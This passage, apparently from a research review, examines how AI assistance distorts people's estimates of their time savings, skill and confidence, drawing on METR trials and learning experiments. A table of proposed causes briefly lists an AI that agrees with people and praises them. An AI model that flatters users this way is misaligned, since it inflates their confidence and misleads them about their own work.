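| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

(The minus signs are easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged, when it had in fact gone from a slowdown to a speedup.)

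Both confidence intervals in the second trial include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the trial's estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

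This argument is plausible, but it relies partly on developers' judgement of where AI helps, which the first trial gave reason to doubt. The missing tasks are the ones on which developers *expected* AI to help most. If those expectations were poor, leaving the tasks out would bias the result less than METR suggests, though they would have to be very poor for it to cause no bias. METR also interviewed participants before concluding that developers in early 2026 were probably saving more time than a year before. It calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

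The 19% slowdown and the gap of 39 percentage points between believed and measured time savings are therefore both out of date as descriptions of how AI affects programmers. No newer figure has replaced the gap, because METR's report on the second trial doesn't compare participants' estimates of the time saved with the measured times.

More recent work has mostly avoided asking people to give up AI. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is the gain from a better model, not from having AI at all. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the whole gain at Anthropic, whose staff were merging eight times as much code a day in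 the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa's models imply that AI coding tools at least doubled what a researcher there could get done. But the estimate depends on a line of code being worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

People's own estimates are higher still. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast, while the returning developers' 18% time saving is a speedup of about 1.2 times. The difference between these speedups doesn't measure overestimation, because the survey covered different people, different work and newer tools. The survey also probably attracted enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

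People's own estimates of the time AI saved them are sometimes lower than estimates made by other methods. METR (2026) also analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, a programming agent, during January. A language model used the session transcripts to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. These estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times the time staff actually spent, depending on the person. Several staff members also estimated their own time savings, and all of their estimates were lower than those from the transcripts.

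The staff may have underestimated their savings, but the language model may also have overestimated them. It gave longer times than people did for most of the 34 sessions used to check it. Since nobody did the work without AI, we can't tell which estimate was closer. The participants were also unusual, because they worked for the organisation that had made the 2025 slowdown famous. METR employees also gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR leans slightly towards thinking that the earlier result had made them more realistic, but it could equally have made them too sceptical.

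### The speedup illusion on small tasks

A programmer can't easily repeat a two-hour task without AI, but people also misjudge the savings on tasks that take a minute or two. Yu and colleagues ran three studies with 2,691 people in total, and published their plans for all three beforehand. In the second study, which the opening section described, mostly different people predicted the times and did the tasks, with or without GPT-4o. The researchers say there is a speedup illusion when

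t̂_H − t̂_A > t_H − t_A

Here t_H is the average time people need alone, t_A is the average time they need with AI, and the hats mark predictions. In seconds, the two sides were

predicted saving: 99.0 − 43.3 = 55.7

actual saving: 93.7 − 86.2 = 7.5

Even the 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. Almost 90% of the gap between the two savings comes from people underestimating the time they needed with AI.

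People expected a smaller time saving from a human helper than from AI. When Yu and colleagues asked other participants to imagine help from a highly intelligent person, those participants predicted saving only about 11 seconds. Nobody timed people working with such a helper, so it isn't clear whether that prediction was more accurate.

To see where the time went, the researchers split it into three parts:

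t_A = t_P + t_M + t_R

These are the time spent prompting, the time the model takes to respond, and the time spent reading and using the response. Prompting took 48.7 seconds, and reading and using the response took 37.6. These add up to the full 86 seconds, so one of them must include any waiting. The wait was probably short. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average wait of 2.9 seconds in a smaller study of 1,237 people doing similar tasks.

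Prompting alone therefore took longer than the 43 seconds people had predicted for the whole task. They may have thought of how fast the chatbot answers and forgotten about their own part in the work. But using AI didn't add all of the prompting time. In the smaller study, prompting time started with the chat's first message, so it presumably included reading the task, which people working alone also had to do.

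On the easiest tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, people took 70 seconds with AI and 60 without it. A faster model would hardly change this, because people spent almost none of the 70 seconds waiting for the model. AI could save time on harder tasks, and in the smaller study it saved an average of 26 seconds on the harder half. But on one logic puzzle, people predicted that AI would save them more than two minutes and instead took nearly two minutes longer with it, apparently because they had to work through GPT-4o's long and confusing explanations.

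Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake lower effort for saved time, because AI made the tasks in the smaller study feel easier even when it didn't make them quicker. That could explain why someone overestimates the savings just after finishing a task. It explains these results less well, because the people who made the predictions hadn't done the tasks. They could only have drawn on earlier experience with AI, yet people who used AI often made errors about as large as those who seldom used it.

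### Using AI made the illusion stronger

The third of the larger studies randomly assigned 592 people to do two tasks with AI, two tasks alone, or no tasks. They then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. People who started alone didn't use AI less than those who did no tasks first, so the difference seems to come from having used AI earlier.

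People who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone. In fact, those who chose AI for these tasks took about seven seconds longer than those who worked alone. But the shift in opinion was small, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and both groups still tended to think working alone was faster. Participants gave their views immediately afterwards, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts.

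Using AI wouldn't correct the error, because someone who does a task with AI learns how long it takes with AI, but not how long it would have taken alone. Even the developers in METR's first trial, who did some tasks with AI and some without and so could compare them, didn't correct their error.

People may not realise how often they use AI. In the first study, people said they would rather use AI on 33% of the tasks, while others who had a chatbot on the page used it on 47%. Yu and colleagues call this an error of self-estimation, which is a bit strong, because the question was how people would prefer to do a task. Someone can prefer to do sums in their head but still use a chatbot that is right below the answer box.

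### Can people judge the quality of assisted work?

In 2022, Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security. Some could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The study is better evidence than most because it had an unaided control group, but Codex is now several generations out of date. The result shows that people using AI can do worse work and be more confident in it, but we can't tell from it how common this is today.

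In METR's 2025 trial, AI seems to have made little difference to quality. The projects had strict standards, and another developer usually reviewed the code before it was merged. The quality of the finished code and the time developers spent changing it after review were similar with and without AI. Developers rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote. So they were critical of the AI's work, even though they overestimated the time it saved. Nobody checked whether they rejected the right suggestions.

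Most workplaces don't check work this carefully, and the person who finds the errors may not be the one who used AI. *Vibe Coding* describes data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for tracking software teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than those gains. A developer on one of these teams could be about right that AI saves them an hour a day without knowing that a colleague spends much of that hour reviewing the result. These figures don't come from an experiment, though, so bugs may have increased for other reasons. And if reviews and bugs took up little time to begin with, they can grow quickly and still take less time than AI saves.

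METR's survey included a rough check on whether people's work had become as valuable as they said. Seven respondents had claimed on at least two questions that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others and couldn't judge another two. It thought the last one did have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though perhaps not enough to make it ten times as valuable. The check is weak evidence about ordinary users, because people who give the most extreme answers are the most likely to have exaggerated, and some valuable work isn't public.

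None of these studies asked professionals to grade a particular piece of their own AI-assisted work and then compared that grade with an independent one. A firm that wanted to know whether its analysts can judge their AI-assisted reports would need that comparison, both for those reports and for ones written without AI.

### What surveys of time saved can show

Employers often measure the benefit of AI by asking staff about it. *Beyond the Commit* (2026), for example, describes a company-wide survey that asked developers how satisfied they were with AI coding tools and how much time they thought the tools saved. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found that results based on people's opinions were largely positive, while objective measurements and statistical tests produced many more neutral and negative results.

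This fits the idea that people overestimate the benefits but doesn't prove they do, because the opinions and the measurements mostly come from different studies. Wittig and colleagues counted 187 ways of measuring productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study used about five of them. METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

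An accurate answer can also be misleading. Suppose an analyst used to spend an eight-hour day writing one market report. With AI, the report takes six hours, and the analyst spends the other two making interactive charts that would have taken 16 hours by hand. The day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the analyst can truthfully say that AI made them three times as fast. But if hardly anyone needed the charts, the real gain is much closer to the two hours saved on the report, a speedup of a third.

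METR's survey therefore asked about value as well as speed. Respondents reported a median speedup of three times, but a median increase in value of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Two of the phrasings should have produced equivalent answers but produced noticeably different ones. One asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and the other asked about a fraction of the value. If an employer gets 1.4 from one survey and 2 from the next, the difference may be due only to the wording.

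The word "faster" is ambiguous. Someone who finishes a two-hour job in one hour has saved 50% of the time but worked 100% faster. If half the staff report the time saved and half report the increase in speed, the average of their answers means very little.

The 39-point overestimate comes from 16 people using tools from early 2025. There is no reason to expect the same error with other tools or other jobs, so subtracting 39 points from other staff's estimates would not reliably correct them. Repeating a survey may not show whether AI is becoming more useful either, because the error can change as people's expectations change. Expectations may rise with news about AI, or fall after a widely reported study, as perhaps happened among METR's own staff.

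Surveys still show what people believe about AI's benefits, which matters because people decide when to use AI based on those beliefs. But they are weak evidence of how large the benefits are, and weaker still when a lot depends on the answer. Anthropic cited a survey of its staff in a February 2026 report on the risks of its models, partly to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were framed poorly, and it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

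METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work, because managers and researchers may give more grounded answers. Managers see the work of many people and may notice burdens that fall on someone else. But like the people doing the work, they don't see how long it would have taken without AI. Knowing a lot about the subject doesn't guarantee a good estimate either, since the economists and machine learning experts who made forecasts for the 2025 trial overestimated the benefits of AI by more than the developers did.

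## Do people know what they can do without the AI?

People often don't know what they can do without the AI, although the evidence is mixed. In the best experiment on the question, school students who practised maths with a chatbot did worse on the exam than students who practised alone, but didn't think they had learned any less. Programmers in a later experiment also learned less with AI, but they seem to have known it.

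### Losing a skill, never learning it and misjudging it

A skill can fade or fail to develop, and the person may or may not realise it. Suppose three analysts guess their scores before taking a 20-question test about their market without a chatbot.

| Analyst | Score a year ago | Score now | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Carla | 15 | 15 | 19 |

Ana has lost skill since she started using the chatbot. Ben is new and has used it from the start. He has learned almost nothing in a year, while colleagues who trained without it usually reached a score of 12. Ana and Ben both know exactly how skilled they are, but they need practice. Carla is as skilled as ever but overestimates her score by four, so she needs to see her actual score.

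Researchers need a test from before Ana used AI to show that she has lost a skill. To show that AI held Ben back, they need to compare him with people who learned without it. They also need to ask Ana and Ben to find out whether either has noticed.

Most of the experiments so far concern people like Ben, who were learning something new.

### Koch's decoupling model

Koch has developed the idea of decoupling into a model of how AI separates skill from confidence. People judge themselves by their output, so when AI improves the output but not their understanding, they think they have improved too.

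Koch describes this with four variables: output, understanding, self-assessment and calibration. Decoupling has three conditions:

ΔOutput ≫ ΔUnderstanding

ΔSelf-assessment ≈ ΔOutput

ΔCalibration < 0, or no change

Here Δ is the change that comes with using AI, and ≫ means "is much greater than". Koch expects people with real expertise, outside feedback or a habit of reflection to be less affected, because they can judge themselves by something other than the output.

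The second condition is ambiguous. Suppose an analyst's unaided reports earn 60 points out of 100, and the analyst rates them at 65. With a chatbot, the reports earn 85 and the analyst's rating rises to 90, but the analyst understands the market no better. If the analyst is rating their own ability, their overestimate has grown from 5 points to 30. If they are rating the report, it is still 5.

People can tell, at least roughly, what they can do without the AI from what they can do with it. In the first law school experiment, participants' estimates implied that ChatGPT helped them solve about five extra problems. A comparison with the older unaided sample suggests that it added about three and a half, so if anything, participants overestimated its help.

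Koch also makes three predictions:

- AI will often improve output more than calibration, especially when the work is easy to judge on the surface but the reasoning behind it is hard to inspect.
- Explanations that are merely fluent will raise people's confidence more than their calibration, while explanations that show where a person's reasoning differs from the model's will improve calibration.
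- AI that completes tasks without leaving people any independent practice will produce larger immediate gains but weaker performance once it is gone.

The first prediction is hard to test as stated because it compares a gain in output with a gain in calibration, and Koch gives no common scale for the two.

Koch is an independent researcher whose March 2026 paper is a conceptual synthesis with no new data. Much of the model comes from joining separate studies. Fernandes and colleagues measured output, self-assessment and calibration in the same people but never tested what those people could do afterwards without ChatGPT, so Koch relies on tutoring research for that. Koch acknowledges that several of the studies cover only parts of the model.

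The paper also presents the law school experiments as evidence that AI widened the gap between people's scores and their self-estimates. But in the second experiment, the gap was about the same with AI as without it. That result meets the third condition only because Koch counts an unchanged gap as meeting it. Koch also cites the fading of the Dunning-Kruger pattern, but the pattern may have faded largely because scores were less spread out with AI.

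### Students who didn't notice what they had missed

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. Some practised maths with GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and a control group had no AI. All the students later took an exam on the material without AI.

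| | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

When the researchers asked students about their learning, those who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam than the control group. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* calls this a significant mismatch between what students thought they had learned and how they performed. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, from the business school where several of the researchers work, adds that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

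This experiment is the strongest evidence that AI can make people worse at judging what they can do alone. The researchers assigned the AI at random, included a control group, and measured both belief and performance. Even if students in every group overrated themselves, that wouldn't explain why the GPT Base group did worse than the control group but rated their learning about the same. We can't tell how many exam marks they misjudged themselves by, because they rated how much they had learned rather than predicting their scores.

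The result is compatible with the law school experiments, in which AI didn't increase overestimation, because participants in those experiments estimated the score they had just achieved *with* ChatGPT, while the students here judged what they had learned for themselves.

The experiment only partly supports Koch's model. Practice scores rose while learning fell, as the first condition requires. But students with GPT Base solved 48% more problems than the control group, so if they had judged themselves by their output, they should have felt that they had learned much more. They apparently felt that they had learned about as much, so they seem to have discounted the chatbot's help, but not by enough.

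The results of this experiment fit Koch's third prediction less well, although Koch cites the experiment in support of the model. GPT Tutor preserved independent practice, so it should have produced a smaller immediate gain than GPT Base, but its gain was more than twice as large. One reason may be that GPT Base often made mistakes and, according to PsyPost, students copied them onto their worksheets without understanding the material.

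The experiment dates from before 2025, and current models rarely make such mistakes in school maths, so the results might be different now. Students would no longer pick up wrong methods from the chatbot, which should help them. But their practice sheets would be nearly perfect, so they would have even less reason to suspect that they hadn't learned the material.

More recent data from China show a similar split between assisted and unaided work. Among 26,811 pupils, AI use was associated with 18% higher homework scores and a fall in homework time from 64 to 45 minutes, but also with exam scores about 20% lower (Rijo, 2026, *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*). *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the researchers suggest AI gives pupils a deceptive sense of fluency. The study was observational, so pupils who were already struggling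 may have been more likely to use AI.

### Programmers who knew they had learned less

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. The study was part of a research programme at Anthropic. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before, and then took a quiz on the library without AI.

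In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not. The headline figure is "17%", as in Bastani and colleagues' experiment, but here it is a gap of 17 percentage points, so the AI group's average was about a quarter lower. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points.

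In a survey after the quiz, programmers rated how much they had learned on a seven-point scale. The group without AI reported learning more, which was consistent with its higher quiz scores. Some of those who had used AI wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had a lot of gaps in their understanding, and wished they had paid more attention to the library.

They may have realised this only because of the quiz, since struggling through 14 questions about Trio shows someone how well they know it. If Shen and Tamkin had asked before the quiz, when the code was working and the assistant had sorted out any problems, the answers might have been quite different. Even after the quiz, the two groups found it about equally hard, though the AI group had done much worse, so that group may have noticed only part of the difference.

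Nobody in the experiment had any skill with Trio to lose, although Shen and Tamkin describe their result as an "erosion" of skills. Like the maths students, the programmers who used AI failed to learn something that others learned. How they used it seems to have mattered. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, almost as high as the average without AI, while the four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI, so the more capable ones may have asked better questions.

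Programmers outside experiments also suspect that they are learning less. Most of the developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One said it sometimes felt as though "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". Programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported reading documentation less often when they worked with AI, and learning fewer new programming languages or learning them more superficially. Neither study tested their skills, so they could be overestimating or underestimating how much learning they lose. But their suspicions count against the idea that people who use AI don't notice any loss.

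### Heavy users who felt they had learned more

In a third study, published in *Interactive Learning Environments* in June 2026, the students who scored lower reported learning more. Researchers at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea had 88 students work on high-school-level questions. They randomly assigned the students to use GPT-4o while learning a concept, while solving problems or while reviewing their answers, according to Asia Research News' *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning*.

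Students who used GPT-4o to solve problems did better on a later test than those who used it to learn the concept. Within the problem-solving group, however, students who usually relied heavily on AI tended to score lower, but they were more satisfied and felt they had learned more.

*You Did Not Learn That With AI* (Illingworth, 2026) concludes that the false confidence is "coming from the tool". The study can't show that, because the researchers randomised only the stage at which students used AI, not how much they depended on it. Students who find the material hard may rely on AI more and also score lower, with or without it. Students who like AI enough to use it all the time will probably speak well of a study session that involved it. These tendencies would produce the whole pattern even if GPT-4o had no effect on anyone's learning or confidence.

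The groups were also small. If they were of equal size, about 29 students used AI to solve problems. With that many students, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 before researchers can distinguish it from zero. Only unusually large estimates are that high, so the ones that reach it tend to exaggerate the real relationship.

A student may feel that a session taught them a great deal and still correctly expect to get half the questions right, so feeling that they learned a lot isn't necessarily a mistake. To find out whether students misjudge their ability, researchers can ask them to predict their score just before an unaided test. *Designing Against Deskilling* did this, and learners underestimated their scores whether they had practised with AI or without it.

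### Web search and the sense of knowing

Web search offers an easier way to test whether a tool can inflate people's sense of their own knowledge. In 2015, the psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked some people to search online for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, and asked others not to use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects without looking anything up. Those who had searched online rated themselves higher.

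The searchers can't have felt more knowledgeable because they had learned something relevant, since reading about zips doesn't teach people about the weather. The effect appeared even when their searches found no answer. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for knowledge of their own. But they compared the groups' ratings with each other, not with actual explanations, so the higher ratings could in principle have been more accurate. The review of doctors' self-assessment noted that later attempts to find the same error haven't always succeeded.

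Ren suggests that chatbots may have a stronger effect than search engines because they supply a finished explanation instead of separate pieces of information. That is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to ask people about subjects they hadn't discussed with the AI, as Fisher and colleagues did for search engines. None of the studies of unaided skill described here did that.

### What ten minutes of help did

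People can do worse without AI after using it only briefly. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some practised with GPT-5, which had the solution to each problem and would give it to anyone who typed "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

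| | Solved after AI | Solved without AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect because its screening left weaker people in the AI group. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions, including a few for inattention, removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

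Part of the remaining gap comes from people giving up, because a skipped problem counted as unsolved. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the fraction problems they tried, and the others solved about 83%. For reading, the figures were about 83% and 90%. "Loss of skill" is a strong term for this, since people don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The people without AI had also just practised on 11 or 12 problems, one of which reappeared in the fractions test.

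The second experiment did include an initial test, so people's final scores can be compared with their earlier ones. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 11 points lower at the end than at the start, while people without AI scored about the same both times. Those who had asked for hints did slightly better than at the start. As with the programmers, though, people chose how to use the AI.

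Liu and colleagues did not ask participants how well they thought they would do, so the study can't show whether they noticed. Participants may have skipped more because they felt less capable, or only because they resented doing what GPT-5 had been doing for them. The researchers suggest that people who never work independently "never learn what they are capable of". This may well be true, but to test it, an experiment would have to ask people to estimate their own performance.

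People can also be too pessimistic about AI's effects. In an experiment on writing cover letters, people who practised with AI improved more on a writing test a day later than people who practised without it. Outsiders who were asked to forecast the result expected AI to impair learning.

### Tests that people take with AI anyway

People need a test on which they work alone to find out what they can do without AI, and such tests are becoming harder to arrange. In an early pilot of their programming study, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use other AI tools, so some of the scores they counted as unaided may have involved AI.

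The same problem affects ordinary students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by about 27% relative to graph problems.

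On supervised tests, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would take someone from 70% right to about 64%. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. The data don't show which students used AI, but it is hard to think of another change that would move the two results in opposite directions.

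Rismanchian and colleagues didn't measure what students believed about their own ability, but a student who took only the unsupervised tests would have had good reason to think they were getting better at maths.

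## Why does AI help change people's confidence?

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the best evidence is for those that raise people's opinion of the AI rather than of themselves. Someone who thinks highly of a chatbot will also think highly of the work they did with it, even if they don't believe they have become cleverer. The studies differ in what they asked people to judge and in which AI they used.

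| Proposed cause | What people judged | AI used |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's confidence spreads to the user | Their own predictions | A simple classifier |
| Longer explanations convince people | The AI's answers | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, a small GPT-4o |
| People expect AI to help | Their own performance with and without it | None (a sham) |
| People forget which work was theirs | Who came up with each idea and text | A small GPT-4.1 |
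| The AI agrees with people and praises them | Their own guesses, opinions and traits | Mostly GPT-5 models and others from 2025–26 |

A further proposed cause, that people lose the effort and mistakes they would otherwise learn from, has hardly any direct evidence.

### Picking up the AI's confidence

People who make decisions together tend to become about equally confident. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this also happens with an AI. The 270 participants predicted whether various people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age and occupation. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again, and rated their confidence in each from 51% to 100%. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence also averaged about 80%. Participants were right 64% of the time on their own.

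In the middle stage, participants rated their confidence in their own prediction before they saw the AI's. The researchers measured how far each person's average confidence was from the AI's. This distance shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when the AI was introduced, and was still 0.30 smaller after the AI was removed. These changes are only about two points of confidence, judging by the spread among people who used the AI as an adviser. But most participants were already overconfident and less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence made their calibration worse, while their accuracy didn't change.

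The experiment doesn't show that the AI's confidence caused the change in people's confidence, because everyone saw the same AI and nobody made all 120 predictions without one. Most people's confidence started below 80%, so if practice alone had raised it, it would also have moved closer to the AI's. Li and colleagues reply that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, but regression to the mean would lower some of their confidence even without the AI's influence. Koch writes that people who had used a "high-confidence AI" stayed more confident, which suggests a comparison with a less confident AI, but the experiment didn't include one.

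A better test would give people the same advice with different levels of stated confidence. The experiment on white blood cells in the opening section came close to this. Only the novices who saw the AI's understated probabilities became better calibrated. These novices had been overconfident, so this is what one would expect if people pick up the AI's level of confidence.

Feedback weakened the effect in Li and colleagues' experiment. Some participants were told after every prediction whether they had been right. Once the AI was removed, their confidence was no longer clearly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. People may adopt an AI's confidence mainly when they have little else to judge their performance by, as is usually the case for an analyst writing a market report.

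### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. For 179 of these people, the researchers also varied the length of the model's explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence.

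People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no explanation. But the longer text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their confidence was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, both close to chance. The AUROC of the models' internal probabilities was much higher, at about 0.75 to 0.78.

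Longer explanations also contain more reasons, so people may have responded to the reasons and not the length. Trusting a colleague more when they can give reasons is sensible because people usually find it harder to justify a wrong answer, but a chatbot can do so quite easily. Most participants also knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they changed it, they were right less often than the model (33% against 39%). An expert might have used the extra detail to find mistakes.

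Koch extends the finding by suggesting that people who read a detailed explanation may also overrate their *own* understanding. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test this, but one of their results is slight evidence against it. After the multiple-choice questions, participants estimated how many similar questions they would get right. The median estimate was between 30% and 45%, depending on the topic. In earlier research, people without special knowledge got 35% of such questions right. So reading a chatbot's explanations of 40 questions didn't leave people with a high opinion of their own knowledge. But everyone read explanations of several lengths, so the estimates can't show whether the longer ones had any effect.

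This evidence comes from old models that got 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. None of the other studies described here repeats the comparison with a current model.

### Feeling helped by an AI that isn't there

To isolate the effect of expectations, researchers have told people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. In *AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), 64 people had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. For half of the task, they believed an AI was adjusting the pace to their performance and to their stress, which electrodes on their fingers supposedly measured.

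The researchers told about half of the participants that the system had improved other people's performance, and told the rest that it had made performance worse and was "unreliable" and "risky". Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and afterwards both still thought it had helped. In a second study with 95 people online, the negative description again did not lower expectations.

The second group probably didn't believe the warning, since a system that adapts to your stress sounds helpful even if you're told otherwise. If they had been telling the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, they would have said that the AI had harmed them. Participants also did slightly better when they thought the AI was on, so they may have been partly right that it had helped.

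Thomas Kosch and colleagues found no such improvement in two earlier experiments, reported in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022). People solved word puzzles with what they believed was an adaptive AI, and how it was described affected their subjective ratings but not their error rate. Kloft and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Villa and colleagues in which high expectations of a sham AI led people to take more risks.

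Expectations could account for much of people's confidence with real chatbots too. In the first law school experiment, people's estimates of their scores were almost as high before they started as afterwards. However, high expectations are partly justified with a real chatbot. The results of the sham experiments don't depend on any model, but people have had several years of experience with chatbots since then and may now expect more or less from AI than those participants did.

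### Forgetting whose idea it was

In *The AI Memory Gap*, 184 people each came up with 40 ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and wrote a sentence about each one. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, said whether the idea behind each one had come from them or from working with the AI, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

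| Idea | Sentence | Source of idea correctly identified | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92% | 85 |
| With AI | Own | 38% | 80 |
| Own | With AI | 64% | 80 |
| With AI | With AI | 79% | 79 |

When people wrote their own sentence about an AI's idea, they usually claimed the idea as theirs. They were less accurate than a coin flip at identifying whose idea it was, yet only five points less confident than when they had done everything themselves. In these cases, their confidence also barely differed between right and wrong answers.

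The test showed people the sentence but not the original idea, so they probably worked out the source from that. Over half mentioned using the writing style as a clue. If the sentence sounded like them, they would assume the idea was theirs too. This test makes people's memory look worse than a test that shows them the idea itself, but it resembles the situation of an analyst rereading an old report.

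People sometimes credited the AI with their own ideas, especially when it had written the sentence. When they couldn't remember who had written a sentence, they more often guessed the AI. But overall, they mistook the AI's ideas for their own more often than the reverse, so forgetting could gradually make people overestimate their creativity. The study didn't measure how creative participants thought they were, so it doesn't show that this happens.

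Participants also overrated how well they remembered, but their estimates covered work done both with and without AI, so we can learn little from this about AI's effect. Forgetting can't explain why people overestimate a score they achieved a few minutes ago. It is more likely to matter when someone looks back over months of work, for example in an annual review.

### Losing effort and mistakes as clues

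People judge their work partly by how hard it was. When a chatbot does the work for them, they lose this clue and the chance to notice their own mistakes. Koch argues that people who rely on AI therefore lose both practice and the signal that their skills have declined.

This explanation is plausible, but no experiment described here has isolated it. Cheatle and Banks' experiment on diagnostic decisions comes closest, and the people in it who handed over the most work became underconfident. So doing less of the work doesn't simply make people more confident.

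The law school experiments also count somewhat against the idea that people need their own effort to recognise their mistakes. If they did, people with ChatGPT should have been worse than people without it at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but the two groups were about equally poor at it. Effort may be a poor guide on these problems even for people working alone. ChatGPT may also have given people a new clue, since they could notice when its answer differed from their own first guess.

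Shaw and Nave found that people were as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. This fits the loss of error signals better, but people who simply trusted the AI would have behaved the same way. A study could test the idea by having half of the participants attempt each problem before seeing the AI's answer, and then having everyone submit the AI's answer. The submitted work would be identical, so any difference between the groups in how well people judged their own skill would come from the attempt.

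How much effort people hand over is also related to how much they trust the AI and themselves. Koch summarises a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers, in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their effort, and it can't show whether these attitudes came before the changes in effort or after them.

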